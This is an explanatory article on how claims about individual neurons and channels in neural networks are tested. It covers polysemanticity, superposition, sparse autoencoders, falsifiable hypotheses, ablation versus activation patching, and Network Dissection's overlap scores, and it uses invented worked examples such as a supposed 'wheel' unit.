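# Testing claims about individual units in neural networks

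## Units in neural networks and the claims made about them

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a very large number of small calculations. A training procedure, rather than a person, adjusts the numbers in those calculations, sometimes billions of them, until the outputs are good. As a result, even the people who trained the network don't know exactly how it works. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to find out by studying the calculations inside trained networks.

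Many findings about neural networks claim that one small part of a network does a particular job, such as detecting curves, detecting dogs, or tracking whether a review is favourable. Researchers disagree about how far to trust these findings. According to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), many researchers took meaningful neurons almost for granted, while many others thought the known examples were mistakes.

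### Layers, neurons and channels

The sums come in layers, and each layer works on the numbers from the layer before it. A neuron is one such sum. For example, a neuron might take as input the brightness of three neighbouring pixels, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and have learned the weights 1, −2 and 1 and a constant of −0.5 in training. If the pixels are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8, the neuron multiplies each by its weight, then adds the results and the constant to get 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 1.0. If all three pixels are a grey of 0.5, the sum is −0.5. Many networks then apply ReLU, which replaces any negative number with zero, so the grey pixels give 0. The final number is the neuron's activation.

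It is easy to see from these weights that the neuron responds to a dark pixel between two bright ones. This is much harder deeper in a network, because a neuron there may take inputs from hundreds of other neurons, and what those respond to is also unknown at first.

Convolutional networks, a common design for images, apply the same weights at every position. Sliding the example neuron along a row of five pixels (0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8) gives activations of 1.0, 0 and 0. These activations form a channel, which records the response to one pattern at every position in the image. Researchers who want a single number for the whole image usually take the channel's average or maximum. In a language model, a neuron gives one activation per token (a word or piece of a word).

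*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" for any part of a network that produces one number from an input. Neurons and channels are units, and so is a weighted mixture of neurons, known as a direction. An attention head, a larger component of language models, is not a unit because it produces many numbers at once.

### Why researchers look at single units

The practice has a precedent in neuroscience. In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) inserted tungsten electrodes into the brains of 40 anaesthetized cats, projected patterns of white light onto a screen, and recorded from 303 cells one at a time. They classed 233 of the cells as "simple". The patch of retina where light can affect a simple cell is divided into side-by-side regions with straight borders. Light raises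 the cell's firing in some regions and lowers it in others. For many of these cells, the best still stimulus was a narrow slit of light at a particular angle. Turning the slit slightly could abolish the response, and diffuse light over the whole patch had little or no effect. After mapping the regions, Hubel and Wiesel could usually predict, at least roughly, how the cell would respond to a new shape. For the other 70 cells, which they called "complex", maps made with small spots of light did not allow such predictions.

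The two found the right stimulus partly by luck. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, recounts that in 1958 they had been recording from one cell for several hours when they slid a glass slide with a black dot into their projecting instrument and the cell "went off like a machine gun". The cell was responding to the faint moving shadow of the slide's edge, not to the dot.

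In 1972 the physiologist Horace Barlow generalized from results of this kind to his "neuron doctrine", the theory that perception rests on the activity of fairly few cells, each of which stands for something specific in the world. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present what came next as a warning in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Neuroscientists moved towards population coding, the view that many cells carry information jointly. For example, experimenters could still tell from activity in the prefrontal cortex which task an animal was doing, even after leaving out every cell that was selective on its own. So a finding about one cell may be correct and still be a poor guide to how the brain performs the task.

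Single units remain attractive despite this, because naming a network's parts makes it readable. Olah and colleagues traced a unit for cars in an image classifier called InceptionV1 and found that its weights favour windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. This explains how the unit detects cars only if the units feeding into it do respond to windows and wheels, so a wrong name in an earlier layer undermines every explanation that depends on it.

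### How a unit gets its name

To name a unit, researchers usually start by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. They can run a large collection of real images or texts through the network and keep the ones that produce the highest activations, which are the unit's natural exemplars. Or they can generate an image that strongly activates the unit, a method called feature visualization. The method starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the activation, shifts all the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats.

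*Feature Visualization* (2017), an article that did much to popularize the second method, argues that it separates what causes a unit to respond from what merely accompanies the cause. If a unit responds to grass, its natural exemplars may all be photographs of dogs on lawns, and a person might conclude that it responds to dogs. A synthesized image need not include a dog. Without constraints, however, the method produces high-frequency noise that activates the unit strongly but looks like nothing recognizable. Practitioners therefore add constraints that make the image look more natural, and what they see depends partly on those constraints.

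One unit from the article shows how easily a first name goes wrong. A single synthesized image seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. In a set of synthesized images made to differ from one another, some had no eyes, and the common element was a texture like fur. The natural exemplars included a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the unit, so "dog-head detector" would have been a natural but mistaken name. Natural exemplars helped reveal the mistake here, and Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) found in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* that people also predict a unit's response better from them than from synthesized images.

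### Units that respond to several things

Some units respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call them polysemantic. A well-known one in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, according to Olah and colleagues, who checked that it was not detecting some subtle quality shared by cats and cars. *Feature Visualization* had described the same unit three years earlier as responding to cats, foxes and cars, which suggests how loose such descriptions can be. Polysemantic units make a network much harder to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections. The problem seems to be worse in language models than in image models. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cites work by Mor Geva and colleagues in which the neurons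 examined in a small language model responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average.

The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features (properties of the input, such as "contains a car") than it has neurons. For example, a single number could store two features if it is 0.7 when a dog is present and −0.7 when a car is. Applying ReLU to the number recovers the dog, and applying ReLU to its negative recovers the car. If both are present, the values cancel and the network loses both features, but this causes little error if dogs and cars rarely appear together. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks on artificial data and found such arrangements. When given five features and room for only two without overlap, a network kept the two most important if features were often present, and stored more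 as they became rare. They say it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition. Suppose a layer of two neurons represents a dog as (1, 1) and a car as (1, −1). These directions are at right angles, so the features don't overlap, but the first neuron still responds to both dogs and cars.

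The usual proposed remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the activations of one layer of the first. It learns a list of directions, usually far longer than the number of neurons in the layer, and rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few of them. Each direction, with its strength on a given input, is an SAE feature. Researchers hope that the list will have separate entries for "dog" and "car" even where the network's own neurons mix them. But Hu and colleagues stress that the list is not a unique breakdown of the layer, and Shi and colleagues note that an SAE may split one feature of the network into several. SAE features also have no labels, so a person or a language model has to look at each feature's exemplars and write an explanation, a short statement of what it responds to. That explanation can be wrong in all the ways that an explanation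 of a neuron can.

### Four statements in one

Olah and colleagues complained that people lack clear language for the difference between an object detector and a texture detector that happens to go along with the object. The word "detects" hides other differences too. Someone who says that a unit detects X may mean any of these:

1. The unit responds to X.
2. The unit responds only to X.
3. The network uses the unit for X.
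4. People can understand the unit.

The first two are input claims, which describe the inputs that activate the unit. The third is a causal claim about what the activation changes in the rest of the network or in its output. The fourth is partly about people. Each claim can be true while the next is false. In an invented example, an image classifier has a "dog neuron", and a probing dataset (a set of inputs for checking claims) has 1,000 photographs, 100 of them with dogs.

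Suppose a neuron is active on 95 of 100 photographs of dogs and, at about half strength, on 60 of 900 other photographs, nearly all of which show shaggy rugs. The neuron responds to dogs, but not only to dogs, and a researcher who looked at just its twenty strongest exemplars would see twenty dogs and miss this. Pictures of dogs and a sample of other pictures are enough to test whether the neuron responds to dogs. Testing whether it responds only to dogs requires a wide variety of pictures without dogs, and no number of them can settle the question conclusively, since 900 photographs without a mop provide no evidence about mops. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a set of automated tests for explanations of units in language models, measures the two properties separately. "Responsiveness" is high if texts that contain the concept activate the unit more than texts that lack it, and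 "purity" is high if only texts that contain the concept activate the unit strongly. One feature in the paper responded strongly to the word "each" and also to many unrelated words, which lowered its purity.

Even if the neuron were active on every dog and never on rugs or anything else, the network might not use it. The weights leading out of it could all be close to zero, while later layers get their information about dogs from other neurons. Fixing the dog neuron's activation at zero would then leave the network's labels for all 1,000 photographs unchanged. Hu and colleagues give real cases of information that is present but not used. For instance, experimenters can decode the category of a seen object from large parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people then categorize it.

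Evidence about whether a network uses a unit therefore has to come from interventions, in which a researcher changes the unit's activation and measures the effect on the output. In *FADE*, Puri and colleagues multiply a unit's activation by a range of factors and measure how much more often the model then writes about the concept attributed to that unit. But later parts of a network sometimes make up for a missing unit, so an unchanged output does not prove that the unit was unused. A changed output proves only that the unit matters for something. If zeroing the dog neuron ruined the network's recognition of leashes but not of dogs, the network would be using a dog signal to recognize leashes.

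A unit can pass all of these tests and still be unpredictable to people. Suppose two neurons divide the dogs between them according to a fine texture that people cannot see. The neuron under study is active on 50 of the dogs and on nothing else, and zeroing it makes the network miss those 50, so the network does use it to recognize dogs. Yet a person who knows all this can do no better than chance at predicting which of two new dog photographs will activate it. Testing whether people understand a unit therefore requires asking them to predict its response to inputs they have not seen before. Zimmermann and colleagues ran a test of this form, in which crowd workers studied example images for a unit and then had to say which of two new images activated it more strongly.

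An impure unit can also be predictable. The neuron that responds to dogs and rugs is impure, but anyone who knows that it responds to both can predict its activity quite well. Puri and colleagues accept a unit with several unrelated meanings as long as its explanation names them all. Sometimes only the wording of the explanation is at fault. One feature in their study responded to the expression "under someone's belt", but its explanation read "belt". Texts written to fit that explanation were about the wrong kind of belt and did not activate the feature strongly. Adding the words "under someone's" would have fixed the explanation.

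## Turning a claim about a unit into a hypothesis that can fail

The claim "unit 142 detects wheels" is hard to test because it doesn't specify what result would prove it wrong. Its discoverer can say that the unit detects only car wheels if it doesn't respond to bicycle wheels, or that the claim was never about the network's labels if zeroing the unit leaves them unchanged. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific statement must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, applied this standard to research on neural networks and concluded that too much of it rested on untested intuitions.

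Leavitt and Morcos cite earlier calls for more rigour by Lipton (2018) and Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), who tried to clarify what interpretability means and what it is for. Doshi-Velez and Kim also sorted evaluations by how far people take part in them, as Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) recount in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*. There are three kinds: experts do a real task, laypeople do a simplified one, or an automated measure is used with no people involved. Leavitt and Morcos wrote less about definitions and more about how to run a study.

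### Five obstacles

They complain mainly that researchers seldom state a hypothesis concrete enough to fail and say what results they would expect if it were true and if it were false. Researchers also trust methods they haven't verified. Many saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network, look almost the same after someone randomizes the network's weights.

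Pictures make the problem worse, because a striking picture gives a feeling of understanding whether or not it is accurate. Leavitt and Morcos borrow an example from Ferenc Huszár, in which a neuron responds to random noise, like the static on an old television. Each pixel varies around grey, so grey is the most likely value for every pixel, and a method that searches for the neuron's ideal input may return a plain grey square, even though the images that most activate the neuron look like static.

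The other two obstacles are a lack of numbers and a lack of experiments with people. Someone who only looks at pictures can't look at enough of them, and may pick those that fit a favourite idea. And many methods that are supposed to help people understand a network have never faced a controlled test of whether they do. This had not changed much by 2024. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer questions about 617 papers on explaining AI systems from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It found user studies in only 11% of them. (On a sample of 25 answers, it agreed with the human researchers 88% of the time.)

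### Why finding a selective unit proves little

Many findings about single units are existence proofs, in which a researcher looks through a network and finds, for example, a neuron selective for cats. Leavitt and Morcos think such findings are weak evidence about how the network works.

A unit can appear to detect a concept by chance. A layer with 512 units and a list of 1,000 concepts give 512,000 pairs to check. If one in 10,000 unrelated pairs looks convincing, the researcher will find about 51 false detectors. Even a selective unit may not matter to the network. In several experiments that Leavitt and Morcos review, the more selective units were no more important than the rest.

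They contrast this with a study by David Bau and colleagues, who found sets of units in an image-generating network that they could manipulate to control whether windows or people appeared in the picture. A weaker study would have reported only that the units tended to be active when the picture contained windows.

Leavitt and Morcos then show how to strengthen a hypothesis in four steps:

1. **Very weak:** "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function." (A DNN is a deep neural network.) Nobody can test this, because "foundation" has no definite meaning.
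2. **Weak:** If selectivity is important, the network should contain selective neurons. This could be false, but it gives no baseline for how many such neurons to expect by chance, and neurons might be selective for some other reason.
3. **Average:** If selectivity is necessary for the highest accuracy, ablating selective neurons (removing their contribution, for example by fixing their activations at zero) should lower accuracy. This names an experiment and a result.
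4. **Strong:** Ablating neurons selective for a feature such as curves should lower accuracy on images that contain it, such as those of round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. Alternatively, the network may rely more on selectivity spread across many neurons. Then removing a direction that represents curves should do more harm than removing single neurons.

Morcos and Leavitt (2021), in slides for a tutorial of the same title, added some criticisms of the middle versions. A failure to find selective neurons might only mean that the researcher used the wrong method. If ablating *any* neuron lowers accuracy, the average hypothesis passes its test even if selectivity plays no role. The strong version is much better here because it predicts which images the network should classify less accurately, and by how much, and because it has a rival hypothesis.

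### Necessary or sufficient?

The strong version does not separate necessity from sufficiency, although Leavitt and Morcos also say that it does. Both of its experiments remove something from the network, and Leavitt and Morcos point out in the same paper that ablating single neurons cannot show whether selectivity is sufficient for good performance.

It also cannot show, as they acknowledge, that selectivity is necessary in the sense the hypothesis needs. A network that learned with a selective neuron may depend on that neuron, but a network that never developed selective neurons might do just as well. The two experiments do distinguish reliance on single neurons from reliance on mixtures of neurons. The 2021 slides list this comparison among the strong version's advantages and omit the claim about necessity and sufficiency. Even the comparison needs care, because removing a direction may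 remove more of the layer's activity than removing one neuron, and would then do more harm for that reason alone.

To test sufficiency, a researcher has to insert activations, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes how. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, one that produces the behaviour of interest and one that doesn't, and copies some activations from one run into the other. Copying them from the run with the behaviour into the run without it tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying in the opposite direction tests whether they are necessary to maintain it.

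Copying a unit's activation into another run and removing it from its own run can give different results. Suppose that units 142 and 87 both respond to wheels and that the next layer produces the label "car" if either is active. Copying unit 142's activation from a photograph of a car into the run on a photograph of a field produces "car". But removing it from the run on the car doesn't change the label, because unit 87 is still active. Now suppose that the next layer needs both a wheel unit and a window unit. Removing the wheel unit's activation from the run on the car removes the label, but copying only that activation into the run on the field doesn't produce it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for a mathematical model of a single network block, that the effects of patching and ablating a component are generally unrelated, and that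 neither limits the other without further assumptions.

Real networks can have this kind of redundancy. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) looked for neurons in the language model BERT that distinguish AI-written text from human-written text, and selected between 53 and 92 of the model's 9,216 neurons. The study then replaced their activations with averages and measured how well a classifier that reads all the neurons could still tell the two kinds of text apart. Thousands of other neurons carried much the same information, so for five of the six AI text generators, accuracy fell by no more than 0.11 percentage points, hardly different from the effect of replacing random neurons.

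Ablation can test sufficiency if it removes everything *except* the part in question. *Retrieval and competition* (2026) zeroed every component outside a proposed circuit in a model of protein sequences, then checked whether the circuit alone still produced the behaviour.

### A worked example: unit 142 and wheels

In this invented example, a researcher studies a layer of 512 channels in an image classifier and notices that the twenty photographs that most strongly activate unit 142 all show wheels. The claim "Unit 142 detects wheels" could become two hypotheses, one about inputs and one about causes. Before running either test, the researcher writes down everything in the table, along with decisions about awkward cases, such as whether steering wheels count.

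| | Input claim | Causal claim |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Photographs with a visible wheel activate unit 142 more strongly than photographs without one. | The network relies on unit 142's response to wheels when it labels vehicles. |
| Held-out probing dataset | 2,000 new photographs: 500 with wheels, 500 with other round objects, 500 of vehicles with no wheel in view, 500 of other things | 400 new pairs of photographs, each showing one vehicle with its wheels visible and then hidden |
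| Rival hypothesis | The unit responds to anything round, or to vehicles. | The network uses the unit for something other than wheels. |
| Null model | 20 networks of the same design with random weights | The same network with a different channel ablated, for 20 channels that are about as active but don't respond to wheels |
| Score | The chance that a random photograph with a wheel activates the unit more than a random one from a comparison group | The fall in accuracy on visible wheels minus the fall on hidden wheels, after fixing the unit at its mean |
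| Threshold | At least 0.90 against every group, and above all 20 random networks | At least 5 percentage points, and above all 20 other channels |
| Example of a refutation | 0.62 against round objects | Accuracy falls by 8 points on both |

"Held-out" means the researcher did not use these photographs to find the unit. The twenty photographs that suggested the wheel hypothesis can't also confirm it, because they would have fit it equally well even if it were wrong.

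The rival hypotheses determine which inputs the dataset needs. In the input test, a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose the supposed wheel unit actually responds to round things, so it scores only 0.62 at separating wheels from other round objects but 0.99 at separating them from everything else. In an ordinary collection of photographs, perhaps 2% of those without wheels show some other round object. The overall score is a weighted average, 0.02 × 0.62 + 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.98, so the wheel claim passes easily. To discover the mistake, the researcher has to collect photographs of plates, clocks and coins and score them separately.

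The random networks test a different possibility, that any large network contains a channel that separates wheels fairly well. Unit 142 was a promising pick from 512 channels, so for a fair comparison the researcher also picks the channel in each random network that best separates wheels in the *original* photographs, then scores that channel on the new ones. Twenty networks are enough for a rough test, and they take little compute because they need no training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that with B draws from a null model, the smallest possible p-value (the probability of a result at least this good if the null model were right) is 1/(B + 1). For 20 draws that is 1/21, just under the customary threshold of 0.05.

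For the causal claim, suppose the network correctly labels 88% of the vehicles with visible wheels and 71% of those with hidden wheels. If ablating unit 142 lowers these figures to 80% and 70%, the drops are 8 points and 1 point, and the 7-point difference exceeds the threshold. If the figures fall to 80% and 63%, both drops are 8 points, so the network needs the unit, but not specifically for wheels.

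If neither figure changes, the claim that the network relies on the unit has failed. The claim that the unit's signal is sufficient to help the network needs its own prediction. For instance, the researcher could predict that copying unit 142's activations from each photograph with visible wheels into the run on its partner will close at least half of the 17-point gap, raising accuracy from 71% to at least 79.5%.

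### What researchers have asked for since

Researchers now commonly want claims to be falsifiable. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) repeats a definition by Ayonrinde and Jaburi under which an explanation is valid mechanistic interpretability only if it yields testable predictions. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) calls for severe tests, which would probably show that a proposed mechanism was false if it were. But *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) still lists the question of what would make up a comprehensive set of such stress tests as unsolved.

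*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) adds two requirements. Claims should be reproducible, meaning that a method finds the same mechanism across repeated runs and when the data change, and they should predict what a model will do in new conditions. In the paper's example, a program that translates English into Spanish has to choose a gender for "the doctor", and one neuron makes it choose the masculine. In the imagined training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors, so "this neuron responds to doctors" and "this neuron responds to men" fit equally well. Only the first would mean that the program is biased. Deciding between them requires sentences about female doctors, or about men with other jobs, just as the wheel test requires plates and clocks.

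Lee and colleagues also grade four families of methods, including SAEs and probing (training a simple classifier to read a property from activations), and find that none meets all three standards. The grades are rough, since five of the twelve are "maybe" and the paper gives little argument for most of them.

A causal claim also depends on assumptions about the experiment. In the wheel test, the researcher assumes that ablation removes the unit's information about wheels and that this information isn't spread over many other units. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, call such conditions identification assumptions, because the causal conclusion follows from the measurement only if they hold. Economists routinely state theirs. Lin and Liu want interpretability papers to do five things:

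- State in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
- Name the strategy that supports it.
- List the assumptions in a numbered section.
- For each core assumption, give a test, an analysis of what happens if it is violated, or a finding that would count against it.
- Explain how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

They checked ten papers and found no such section, and no test that could have falsified an assumption. They also found no such section in a further audit of 30 papers, but this adds little because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, not the main texts. The ten-paper audit did search the main texts, though one person did all the coding and they chose the papers deliberately.

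A claim can also be worded too strongly for its evidence. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims into three levels that come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For unit 142, a claim at the lowest level is that its activation goes together with wheels. A claim at the next level is that changing the activation changes the network's labels. A claim at the highest level is that one particular photograph would have received another label if the activation had been different. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that readers could take roughly half of them to assert more than the method had shown, for example because the paper used a verb like "encodes". They add that such verbs may just be a convention of the field, so the figure measures loose language more than wrong results.

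In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) studied a small language-model-style network with 104,448 parameters that checks whether brackets match, and set four numerical thresholds in advance for a full explanation of it. One required the explanation's outputs to differ from the network's by less than 0.0001 on a standard measure. The result was 0.000174, and McCann reported a near miss, at 1.74 times the threshold, instead of loosening the claim.

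The explanation also passed the other three bars, but McCann points out that it could hardly have failed them. It consisted of the trained network itself with labels added, so its weights matched automatically. Two of the bars compared the predicted effects of changing parts of the network with the measured effects, and required a correlation of 0.99. The original prediction method gave correlations from −0.63 to 0.59 across five training runs. McCann kept the threshold but switched to a method whose predictions are mathematically guaranteed to equal the measured effects, apart from rounding, so nothing could fail the new test. When McCann used the explanation to predict effects in separately trained networks, where failure was possible, the correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69. Anyone who sets a threshold should therefore also check that a wrong explanation would miss it.

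Hu and colleagues are more concerned with what may follow from a successful test. They offer six principles, which for unit 142 become questions:

- Does the result depend on how the researcher measured it, for instance by using a channel's maximum and not its average?
- Is a single unit the right thing to study, or would a mixture of units explain more?
- Does the network use the information about wheels?
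- What does the unit do with it?
- How does that fit with what other units do?
- What stays the same under other conditions or in another network?

The wheel tests answer the third question fairly well and the fourth hardly at all. Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with zebra finches. Suddenly silencing a brain region disrupts the birds' song immediately because it also disturbs other regions, but after permanent damage to the same region, the song recovers. Likewise, an ablation measures the unit's contribution together with the effects of its removal on the rest of the network. To find the unit's role, a researcher would have to propose an operation, such as "combines with window units to activate a car unit", and predict which later units should change and which should not.

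### Objections to falsification

#### Exploration has to come first

A hypothesis can't be tested until someone has thought of it. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn (2024) argue that interpretability is still at the stage of finding the right hypotheses. A physicist in the 1800s who listed possible explanations for the Sun's energy would have missed nuclear physics, and careful tests of the list would not have helped. Olah and Jermyn also distrust research that defines a number and measures it rigorously but never checks whether it reflects the property of interest. In their own team's work on learning features, summary statistics for a new technique seemed promising until someone examined the features themselves.

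"Reflections on Qualitative Research" proposes looking for a "signal of structure", a pattern too complex to be noise or a product of the instrument. Robert Hooke, for example, could tell without a significance test that he had seen cells under his microscope. The paper identifies such a pattern in the weights between the curve detectors of InceptionV1.

This is a good argument for exploration, and Leavitt and Morcos agree that intuition has to come first, but it is a weaker argument against testing. Olah and Jermyn accept that people could argue over how to interpret those weights, and "these units detect curves" is an interpretation. A striking pattern needs an explanation, but it does not show that the first one proposed is right.

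Statisticians deal with this by separating exploratory from confirmatory research. According to *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025), exploratory research can use any data, while confirmatory research needs a hypothesis and an analysis plan in advance, and often new data. Both are useful, but problems arise when people mistake one for the other. *Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning* (2024) argues that most machine learning research passes for confirmatory but is exploratory. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends the same separation for probing, which would be used to find candidate properties that interventions then test.

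Moshkovitz and colleagues also argue that research on explanations should not put off developing a theory, even though deep learning succeeded before anyone had a theory of it. Deep learning researchers, they say, could clearly see progress because they could measure how much more accurate predictions became. Research on explanations has no such measure, so more methods may only add to the confusion.

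#### The fault may lie elsewhere

A hypothesis rarely predicts anything by itself. *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse*, an analysis of a criminal trial, states the problem in a formula:

H & A₁ & … & Aₙ ⇒ P

Here H is the hypothesis, P the prediction, and the A's are auxiliary assumptions. If P is false, it follows only that H or at least one of the A's is false. Philosophers call this the Quine–Duhem problem. In the trial, a statistician tested whether so many incidents could have happened during one nurse's shifts by chance. The unlikely result counted against chance only if the calculation's other assumptions were realistic.

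In the wheel test, H is the claim about unit 142. The auxiliary assumptions are, among others, that the photographs are labeled correctly, that the channel's maximum is a fair summary of its response, and that later layers don't compensate for an ablated unit. If the result contradicts H, someone defending H could blame any of these assumptions instead.

Physicists have the same difficulty and still reach conclusions. *Model Choice and Crucial Tests* (2018), a study of the Higgs boson's discovery, describes how physicists test auxiliary assumptions separately and use the same ones for both theories they compare. The wheel test can use both methods. A second person can check the labels, and since "wheels" and "round things" are tested on the same photographs, a defect in the photographs is less likely to favour one over the other.

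*A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) describes the view, associated with the philosopher Imre Lakatos, that a new auxiliary assumption is acceptable if it makes the theory explain more, but not if it merely reinterprets the result that conflicts with it. Suppose that unit 142 does not respond to 60 photographs of wheels, and the researcher says that those wheels were too small. That explanation is acceptable if the researcher then predicts that the unit will respond to enlarged versions and tests this, but not if the researcher quietly drops the 60 photographs.

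#### Most explanations are only roughly right

The claim "unit 142 responds to wheels and to nothing else" is almost certainly false if read strictly, because a single odd photograph would refute it. The same is true of nearly every explanation of a unit. A strict true-or-false verdict would therefore fail to distinguish a very good explanation from a useless one, and any score threshold between them is partly arbitrary. The difference between 0.89 and 0.91 is unimportant, particularly when 500 photographs in each group leave an uncertainty of about 0.02 either way.

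A graded score is better suited to this, and McCann's "1.74 times the threshold" is more informative than "failed". But a score needs something to compare it with. Suppose that unit 142 scores 0.62 against round objects, 0.97 against vehicles with no wheel in view and 0.99 against other things. With groups of equal size, its average is 0.86. The researcher should still give up "wheels" if "round things" scores 0.97 on the same photographs, even though 0.86 sounds like a decent approximation.

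## Comparing a description with labelled inputs

The wheel test works only if someone has labelled the photographs that contain wheels. To check an input claim, researchers compare where the unit is active with where the label applies. They have scored this comparison in at least 18 ways, and the same unit can rate as an excellent detector on one measure and a very poor one on another.

### Network Dissection

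The early claims relied on people looking at pictures. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, trained a convolutional network to recognize scenes and reported that some of its units detected objects, although nobody had trained it to do so. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the human judges with a large set of labels.

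Their dataset, Broden, merges five older image collections and covers more than a thousand concepts: objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and eleven colours. Most labels apply to single pixels, so one pixel can be "cat", "leg" and "black" at once. To label a channel, the method goes through these steps:

1. Run every image through the network and record the channel's activation at every position.
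2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each map of activations to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that are both marked and labelled with the concept, and divide by the number that are marked, labelled or both. The counts cover the whole dataset. The result is the intersection over union (IoU), which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap.
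5. Pick the concept with the highest IoU. If the IoU is above 0.04, call the channel a detector for that concept.

A layer's overall score is its number of "unique detectors", meaning the number of different concepts that have a detector, so ten channels that detect dogs count as one.

Bau and colleagues had crowd workers check the labels. For each unit, the workers saw 15 images with the most activating patches highlighted and said whether a phrase described most of the patches. The comparison included only units that people could interpret. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, the workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 82% of the human labels but only 37% of the automatic ones, because Broden has few words for simple patterns.

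The paper's most important experiment tests whether single units are special at all. A layer of 256 channels produces 256 numbers at each position, and endless other sets of numbers could express the same information. For instance, the earlier layer with a dog at (1, 1) and a car at (1, −1) loses no information, although its first neuron responds to both. Szegedy and colleagues had previously found random mixtures of units just as interpretable as the units themselves, which would make studying single units rather arbitrary.

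Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which mixes all 256 channels without losing information, and ran their method again. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller falls. Training therefore does seem to line up concepts with individual units, at least in this layer. This is good evidence because it doesn't depend much on how lenient the cutoff is, since the same cutoff applies before and after the rotation. (Other cutoffs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.)

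### How much overlap makes a detector?

An IoU of 0.04 is a very low threshold for calling a channel a "detector". Suppose 1,000 pixels strongly activate a channel and buses cover 1,000 pixels. At an IoU of 0.04, the two sets share about 77 pixels, so about 92% of the pixels that strongly activate the channel aren't part of a bus, and the channel misses about 92% of the bus pixels.

A score of 0.04 is still far above chance. If each set covers 0.5% of all pixels and the two are unrelated, only about 5 in 1,000 of the pixels in one set will also be in the other. The fixed threshold also limits scores, because the channel can mark only about 0.5% of pixels. A concept that covers 5% of pixels therefore can't score much above 0.1, even if every marked pixel falls inside it. So a score of 0.04 shows that the channel and concept are associated, but we can't infer much from it about how closely.

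Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, examined 49 channels in three networks that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors, with IoUs from 0.04 to 0.17. They used 100,000 photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and 300 of the photographs belonged to one of three bus classes. On average, all 49 channels were more active on buses than on other images. But at most 58 of the 100 photographs that most activated a channel were of buses. For nine channels none were, and one of these nine had the highest bus IoU in its network. The comparison is a little unfair because each ImageNet photograph has a single class, so a street scene with a bus in the background counts as a mistake, but that could hardly explain why nine channels had no bus photographs in their top 100.

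They also looked for detectors in AlexNet, where the best candidates responded to Monarch butterflies. Zhou and colleagues had called a unit an object detector if people saw the same object in more than 75% of the 60 images that activated it most. Unit 1199 in one of AlexNet's later layers easily meets this definition, with Monarchs in 59 of its top 60 images. But the test images included 1,241 Monarchs, so the top 60 contained only 5% of them, and 72 Monarchs did not activate the unit at all.

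A lower threshold includes most of the Monarchs but also a great many other images. Gale and colleagues report that, at the threshold with the best trade-off, more than 99% of the images above it were not Monarchs. Their other figures imply slightly less, at most 98.7%. Monarchs made up only 1,241 of the 721,536 images, so even if a unit were active on 95% of Monarchs and just 1% of other images, 86% of the images that activated it would not be Monarchs. When a concept is rare, a unit can therefore look bad on this measure even though its top 60 images look good.

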